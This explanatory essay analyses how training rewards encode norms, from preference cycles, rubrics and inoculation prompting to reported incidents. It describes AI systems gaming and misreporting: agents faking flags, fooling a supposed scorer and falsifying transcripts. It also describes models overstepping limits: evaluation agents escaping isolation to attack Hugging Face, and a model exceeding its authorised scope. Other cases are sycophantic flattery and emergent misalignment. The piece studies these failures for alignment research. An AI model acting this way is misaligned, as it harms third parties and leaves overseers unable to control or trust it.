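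Adding the audience to the state might help here, though adding memory would not. If Ana, Ben and Carla represent customers in three regions with different manners, Alice can include the region in the prompt, and one reward can then fit all three. This repair fits the theory of Leibo and colleagues, who expect appropriateness to vary between communities. Including the region does not help if the three disagree about the same customer.

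Another option is to model the preferences directly and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, the assistant would choose among the three replies at random with equal probability. When annotators compare this mixture with any single reply, they prefer each half the time.

Even without a cycle, the reward can rank replies differently from the majority. Suppose three of five annotators rank the replies in the order light-hearted, formal, compensation, while the other two find the joke offensive and rank them formal, compensation, light-hearted. A majority prefers the light-hearted apology to each alternative. If annotators compare every pair equally often, however, the light-hearted apology wins 60% of its comparisons and the formal apology wins 70%, because everyone prefers the formal apology to compensation alone. The Bradley–Terry reward then ranks replies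 by these averages, as the Borda count does in voting theory. It puts the formal apology first and predicts that about 58% of annotators prefer it to the light-hearted one, when only 40% do.

Many people would welcome that result, since it avoids a joke that two in five people rank last. But the light-hearted apology would have had the higher reward if the data had not included the compensation reply, so the order of two replies can depend on a third that the assistant never sends.

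### What the reward model can distinguish

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask whether a more detailed representation of replies would help. They measure how much worse a reward model predicts annotators' choices than a perfect predictor would, and split this excess error exactly into two parts:

- **Embedding loss** arises when the representation gives two replies the same features, so that they must receive the same reward.
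- **Agreement cost** arises when the representation distinguishes the replies but no single reward fits the comparisons between them.

Suppose the features record only whether a reply contains an apology. The formal and light-hearted apologies then have identical features, so the reward model must predict an even split between them, although two of the three annotators prefer the formal one. The resulting error is embedding loss. If the features also record tone, the reward model can distinguish all three replies, but it can't represent the cycle in the annotators' preferences, and the error becomes agreement cost.

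Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total error. One part of the bound falls as the representation becomes more detailed, while the other, which depends on how common cycles are, tends to rise. They conclude that both the simplest and the richest representations can be worse than one with an intermediate level of detail.

The experiments used synthetic data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations. As the number of dimensions increased, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

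The two trends are convincing, but they don't imply that Alice should give her reward model less information. A model with more detailed features can always reproduce the rewards of a simpler one by ignoring the extra detail, so its lowest possible total error cannot be higher. In the flower example, the lowest total error is the same with either set of features, about 0.057 per comparison on the scale Dong and colleagues use. Their theorem allows an intermediate optimum because it limits how far apart rewards may be, and those limits change with the representation. Imperfect fitting may also have contributed in the experiments.

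Developers usually train the representation and the reward together, but Dong and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed to find a good balance. In their model of repeated training, neither source of error has to shrink from one round to the next, and the process can settle only when the reward is the same for every reply in the data. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total error grew.

Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, for general preferences, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 very quickly as the number of annotators grows. The proof doesn't establish how often cycles affect norms, because annotators can agree almost unanimously about the important cases even if there is a cycle somewhere among many replies. For example, almost every annotator would reject a reply that insulted the customer, and a scalar reward can represent that preference. Cycles are more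 likely to matter for questions of manners, on which communities differ.

### Rubrics and written rules

Alice can avoid some of these problems by writing down what she wants in a rubric, which is a list of items that are each worth a number of points. The items often come from a policy or a set of principles. A grader, usually another language model, checks a reply against each item, and the reward is the total number of points.

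Suppose a customer asks a company's assistant when her parcel will arrive and whether her neighbour is expecting one too. The company forbids the assistant to discuss other people's deliveries. One reply is charming and well organised but mentions that the neighbour has a parcel coming from a pharmacy. Another curtly gives the arrival time and doesn't mention the neighbour.

| Item | Points available | Charming reply | Curt reply |
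|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct arrival time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has a friendly tone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Has a clear layout | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Offers further help | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Keeps other customers' deliveries private | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 9 |

The charming reply wins, although privacy is worth more than any other item. The three items for style add up to 6, so privacy has to be worth more than 6 for the curt reply to win. For every reply that protects the neighbour to beat every reply that doesn't, Alice would have to make privacy worth more than 10, the total for all the other items. If a colleague later adds two more items on style, worth 2 points each, that threshold rises to 14, although nobody has changed the policy on privacy.

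This is misspecification, and Alice can fix it without changing the form of the reward. For example, she can add a veto that sets the total to zero for any disclosure, however good the rest of the reply is. This gives privacy strict priority over style, and adding more items doesn't weaken that priority.

But a veto is only as reliable as the grader. If the grader misses a disclosure, the charming reply gets all 15 points. If it misses more than 60% of disclosures, the charming reply averages more than 9 points and wins despite the veto. Alice may test the grader before training and find that it misses only 5%. But the reward favours phrasings that the grader tends to miss, such as "someone two doors down is waiting for a prescription", so the assistant may learn to use them during training. The grader may then miss more than 5% of disclosures.

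A rubric keeps the separate judgements until they are summed. If the assistant starts disclosing deliveries, Alice can check the privacy item to see whether the grader missed the breach or the other items outweighed it. With a reward model trained on overall comparisons, she would have only the final number. A rubric therefore partly meets Knoks and Slavkovik's wish for separate reasons, although the training algorithm still receives only the total.

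### Harm as a separate cost

A designer can also keep harm out of the reward. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, in which annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One network learns a reward for helpfulness and another learns a cost for harm. The language model's task is then a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on expected cost, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for harm.

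Annotators also label each reply as harmful or harmless, and the cost model learns to give harmful replies a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The labels thus provide the zero point that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward lacks. If both replies to a prompt reveal an address, annotators can label both as harmful, whereas a comparison would only show which was better.

Negative costs create a problem when the limit applies to the average. Nineteen harmless replies with a cost of −1 each offset one harmful reply with a cost of 19, so the average is zero and satisfies a limit of zero. A very cautious answer about parcel sizes would in effect help offset a disclosure. Alice can prevent this by counting every negative cost as zero.

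A limit on the average rate of violations also permits violations up to that rate, as it did for the courier's garden entries. If only 1% of customers ask about a neighbour's parcel, a limit of one disclosure per hundred replies lets the assistant disclose the information to all of them. To prevent this, Alice would have to apply the limit to those questions alone, which requires identifying them in advance.

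### Moral rewards in games

Games make it easier to tell whether a model scores lower when it behaves well, because their payoffs are explicit. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that records both points and harmful acts such as deception. Agents trained only to collect points tended to behave less ethically, much as a Pac-Man agent eats ghosts when nothing discourages it.

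More recent work trains language models on explicitly moral rewards. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. They wrote the rewards themselves instead of using human comparisons. A rule-based reward subtracts 3 points if the model defects against an opponent who has just cooperated, and a welfare-based reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs.

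Typical payoffs for this game give the following rewards for one round. The last column assumes that the opponent cooperated in the previous round.

| Model's move | Opponent's move | Model's payoff | Welfare reward | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | −3 |

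Whatever the opponent does in a given round, the model earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, but cooperating raises the welfare reward by 2 points. A welfare-maximising model would therefore keep cooperating with an opponent who defected in every round, even though its own payoff would be 0 each time.

The rule-based reward expresses a norm of reciprocity. Once the opponent has defected, both moves earn 0, so the rule permits retaliation without encouraging it. The reward depends on the opponent's last move, which is simple to include in the prompt. If Alice added the penalty to the game's payoffs, the loss of 3 would outweigh the immediate gain of 1 from defecting against a cooperative opponent.

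Tennant and colleagues found that a model could learn the moral strategies, and that moral training could make a selfish model unlearn its strategy. Some of what the models learned carried over to four other games with different payoffs, which is better evidence of a general disposition than good play in the original game.

But the trained models failed some tests that swapped the labels of the two actions. If one label always means "cooperate" during training, a model may learn to produce that label rather than to cooperate, much as the courier could learn to avoid fences instead of gardens.

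*MoralReason* (2025) questions how far the transfer between games generalises, since the games are similar. It uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason about written dilemmas according to a chosen moral theory. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the utilitarian model's alignment with utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological model's alignment with deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657, and it still scored 0.265 for utilitarianism. Virtue ethics remained a problem for the method.

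These scores show that a reward can shift a model towards one theory's verdicts on new dilemmas, but not what the model would do when following those verdicts would lower its payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) studies such conflicts by placing language models in social dilemmas with realistic moral framings and varying how their opponents behave. It notes earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may also leave models open to exploitation by selfish agents, as the welfare reward would in the prisoner's dilemma.

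### The same reward under different instructions

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat for reward and also began to misbehave seriously in other settings. According to the summary in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), an instruction that presented the cheating as acceptable removed the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat.

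A model that exploits a flaw in a test can earn the same reward whether the user wants working code or has asked for any solution that passes. The exploit breaks a norm in the first case but is permitted in the second.

Policies that earn the same return in training can behave differently elsewhere. "Cheat whenever it is rewarded" and "take shortcuts when the user allows them" lead to the same behavior on every training task that permits shortcuts. If training rewards shortcuts that the user has not allowed, only the first policy fits. Two training runs can therefore give identical rewards even though different lessons best explain them, so the reward alone does not determine what a model learns.

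The technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, show the effect most clearly in a setting with no rewards. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate answers to maths questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. They repeated the training on the same answers, but began each example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without this instruction, the resulting model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but hardly ever used capitals.

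They also used the technique against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. One dataset contained code with hidden security flaws. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. An instruction that described the flaws also worked, but a similar one that only said users often ask for code did not.

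Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behavior less. A simple case shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model chooses between two replies and assigns probability p to the one it is being trained to imitate. The standard training step raises that reply's internal score in proportion to 1 − p. If the instruction has already raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, the increase is one-ninth as large, which leaves less change to carry over to other prompts.

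*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with a similar title, reports supporting evidence from four settings. In one, the training answers were code that cheated on tests. In another, they were solutions to maths problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn to agree with users instead of checking their guesses. Instructions that more strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it, but the relationship was noisy. In some cases the technique also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The designer must also know in advance which behaviour to name.

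Both papers trained models to imitate fixed answers, which differs from reinforcement learning in one important way. A model has to produce a reply before it can receive a reward for it. In the case of two replies, the average push is therefore proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (difference in reward)

which is small when p is near 0 or 1 and largest at ½. An instruction that raises the probability of cheating from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the push from about 0.01 to 0.25 times the difference in reward. So an instruction that permits bad behaviour could make a model discover and learn it sooner.

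*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts led models to try risky advice earlier in training in its reinforcement-learning experiments. Models that had received a form of inoculation in a previous training stage were less prone to do so.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculation may hide the wider misbehaviour instead of removing it. Their inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the instruction used in training. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehaviour. Training on answers the model wrote itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, generally reduced the problem without eliminating it.

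Other remedies had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. In another test, they trained the model on recipes, a fifth of which were poisonous. All the poisonous recipes contained fish or seafood. The model always answered harmlessly when a message mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead.

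## Failures observed in deployed and frontier systems

Dubiński and colleagues knew why their model misbehaved because they had put the poisonous recipes in its training data. When a company's model misbehaves, outsiders mostly depend on the company's account of the cause, and companies publish little about their training rewards. These failures are still worth studying because deployed and frontier systems are far more capable than a courier on a grid and can cause real harm.

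A model that breaks a norm may do so for at least four reasons, and each needs different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The reward left the norm out | Training rewarded behaviour that broke the norm as highly as behaviour that obeyed it |
| The reward gave the norm too little weight | Breaking the norm lowered one part of the reward but raised another by more |
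| The form of reward could not express the norm | No choice of numbers would have made obedience the best policy |
| The policy did not generalise | The reward favoured obedience in training, but the model behaved differently elsewhere |

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

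OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score each reply during training. They measure, among other things, whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. The relative weights of these signals affect what the model learns, but OpenAI did not give them.

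An OpenAI update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and said that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed.

A new signal can have this effect even if the primary signal rewards frank replies as much as before, just as extra points for style could outweigh privacy in the parcel assistant's rubric. If the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one, the flattering reply gets the higher weighted average once feedback has more than a third of the weight.

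OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them. In this update, each change had looked beneficial by itself. Separate tests can miss a problem that appears only when the changes are combined. If a frank reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4, the frank reply still scores 0.2 higher after any two changes, but the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher after all three.

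The combined model also went through checks before its release:

- **Tests on fixed datasets** generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** did not explicitly report sycophancy, though some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because the user trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on this reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would do well on those.

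A badly weighted norm against sycophancy best fits OpenAI's account. The norm was not entirely missing, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and the primary reward signal had been restraining it. The earlier version's replies were more balanced, which suggests that a combination of numerical signals can do reasonably well. But the two versions differed in more than the feedback signal, and OpenAI has not published a training run that changed only that signal.

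OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was slightly different. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of a reply soon after reading it. If the harm comes from months of agreeable replies, the reward may have lacked any measure of it, in addition to giving thumbs-up ratings too much weight. Reducing that weight would then only partly help.

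### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names one software vulnerability, and the agent must use it to retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions.

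METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

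Under the instructions, agents would fail if they used anything other than the named vulnerability, but OpenAI used a scorer that checked only the flag. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks, and could have passed by submitting them. However, they had read the paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts for the intended method. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool this supposed check.

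METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. It used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The tools classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The first motive was primary for about 60% and the second for about 30%, although METR did not inspect the classifications closely and considered the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were trying to find solutions online, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. On either account, the agents were trying to get credit for tasks they had not done as instructed.

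The agents generally recognized that they were breaking a norm but were not disposed to follow it. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Ethical objections occasionally had some effect, as when one agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one.

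### What training had rewarded

ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the missing check in its scorer does not explain how the agents had come to behave this way. The explanation has to include their earlier training, which was outside METR's remit. OpenAI reviewed that training itself and gives two examples:

- One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the hidden original and copied it.
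- Another had to make a post on a social media site show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying system and changed it there.

Both agents received a positive reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed systems outside their tasks.

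These examples support the explanation that the norm was missing from the reward, at least on some tasks. OpenAI now plans to use alignment reward models, which identify and discourage unsafe behaviour, across its reinforcement learning and to improve their coverage. The plan suggests that there were gaps, but it does not show whether the models were absent from the two tasks, missed the violations, or imposed a penalty smaller than the reward for finishing.

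There is little evidence that a scalar reward could not have expressed the norm. An agent's transcript records how it got its answer, so a reward could depend on the method. Writing such a reward may still be difficult because users sometimes want clever shortcuts. Transcripts can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small tests, while OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders see. If agents could falsify those logs undetected, no reward based on them could distinguish honest work from a good forgery.

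Checking the method would not have been enough if the penalty for cheating was too small. Suppose an agent has an impossible task, so an honest attempt scores 0. A faked solution scores 1 if nobody detects it, which happens with probability d, and loses c points otherwise. Faking then has an expected score of

d − c(1 − d)

If the only punishment for faking is failing the task, the added penalty c is 0, and faking has a higher expected reward than honesty whenever it has any chance d of succeeding. With c = 1, honesty is better as long as d is below ½. The only penalty in the ExploitGym instructions was failure, which an agent with an impossible task faced anyway. The reward in Cake or Death had the same flaw, since it included no penalty for a wrongful killing.

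Participation in the message board fits this reasoning. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join.

Part of the behaviour looks like faulty generalisation. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes that the habit spread to unofficial channels. In rare cases, training had also reinforced the use of those channels. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no obvious reason to do this, although many of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose.

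The agents' behaviour also depended on their instructions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI replaced the simple instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and software from its coding product. A model then attacked systems outside its task less than 1% as often as before. Being rewarded for cheating may therefore have taught the models to cheat only in some contexts. The published evidence supports both a gap in the training reward and poor generalisation, but it cannot show how much each contributed.

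### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also less reliable in reporting what it had done, and it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original news report did not name these evaluations.

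Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, though it was better than before at finishing its work. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

Bad weights could produce this combination. Like the courier's garden penalty, a penalty for exceeding the agent's authority works only if it outweighs what the agent gains by breaking the norm. Raising the reward for finishing, to stop the agent from giving up too early, also raises that gain, so a penalty that was large enough may become too small.

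A trade-off between finishing tasks and staying within limits does not show that OpenAI added the two together in a single reward. An agent with a strict constraint would also finish fewer tasks if it had to stop and ask permission. The model may instead have learned to ask permission in the situations it met in training but failed to do so in new ones. OpenAI still had to investigate the cause when it shelved the model, so any diagnosis is speculative.

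Evidence about the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company changed its initial training data and the grading used in reinforcement learning. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated cyber scenarios. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

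In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The second reason gets the rule backwards in the tests whose instructions prohibited everything not listed as in scope. A reward that penalised only listed offences could teach a model to make this mistake, but so could many other features of its training, and the test results do not identify the cause.

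### The missing comparison run

The clearest way to attribute a failure to the reward would be to train two copies of a model, changing only the reward, and test both in the same situations. Anthropic's 2025 experiments included a similar comparison, although it changed the instruction instead of the reward. The driving audit had no such comparison, but its reviewers could read the reward functions and calculate which behaviour they favoured.

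Nobody has published either kind of evidence for the failures at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened its isolation, monitoring and alignment training at the same time, so any later improvement could be due to any of the three. It also restricted access to the research model behind most of the attack, so METR could not query it. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but they were so long that it relied on AI tools to read them, and these tools sometimes adopted the agents' viewpoint.

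Real incidents can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive an imaginary examiner. But these incidents are poor evidence of how often rewards fail, because companies have little reason to write long reports about cases where a model obeyed.

In July 2026, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents and investigate, ideally with independent researchers, how the underlying motives arose in training (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could retrain two copies of a smaller model on similar tasks, penalising only one copy for going outside them, and then give both copies impossible tasks. If the penalty stopped the behaviour everywhere, the likely cause would be that the original reward lacked the norm. If the penalty worked only on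 tasks that resembled the training ones, the model would have failed to generalise from a reward that did contain the norm.
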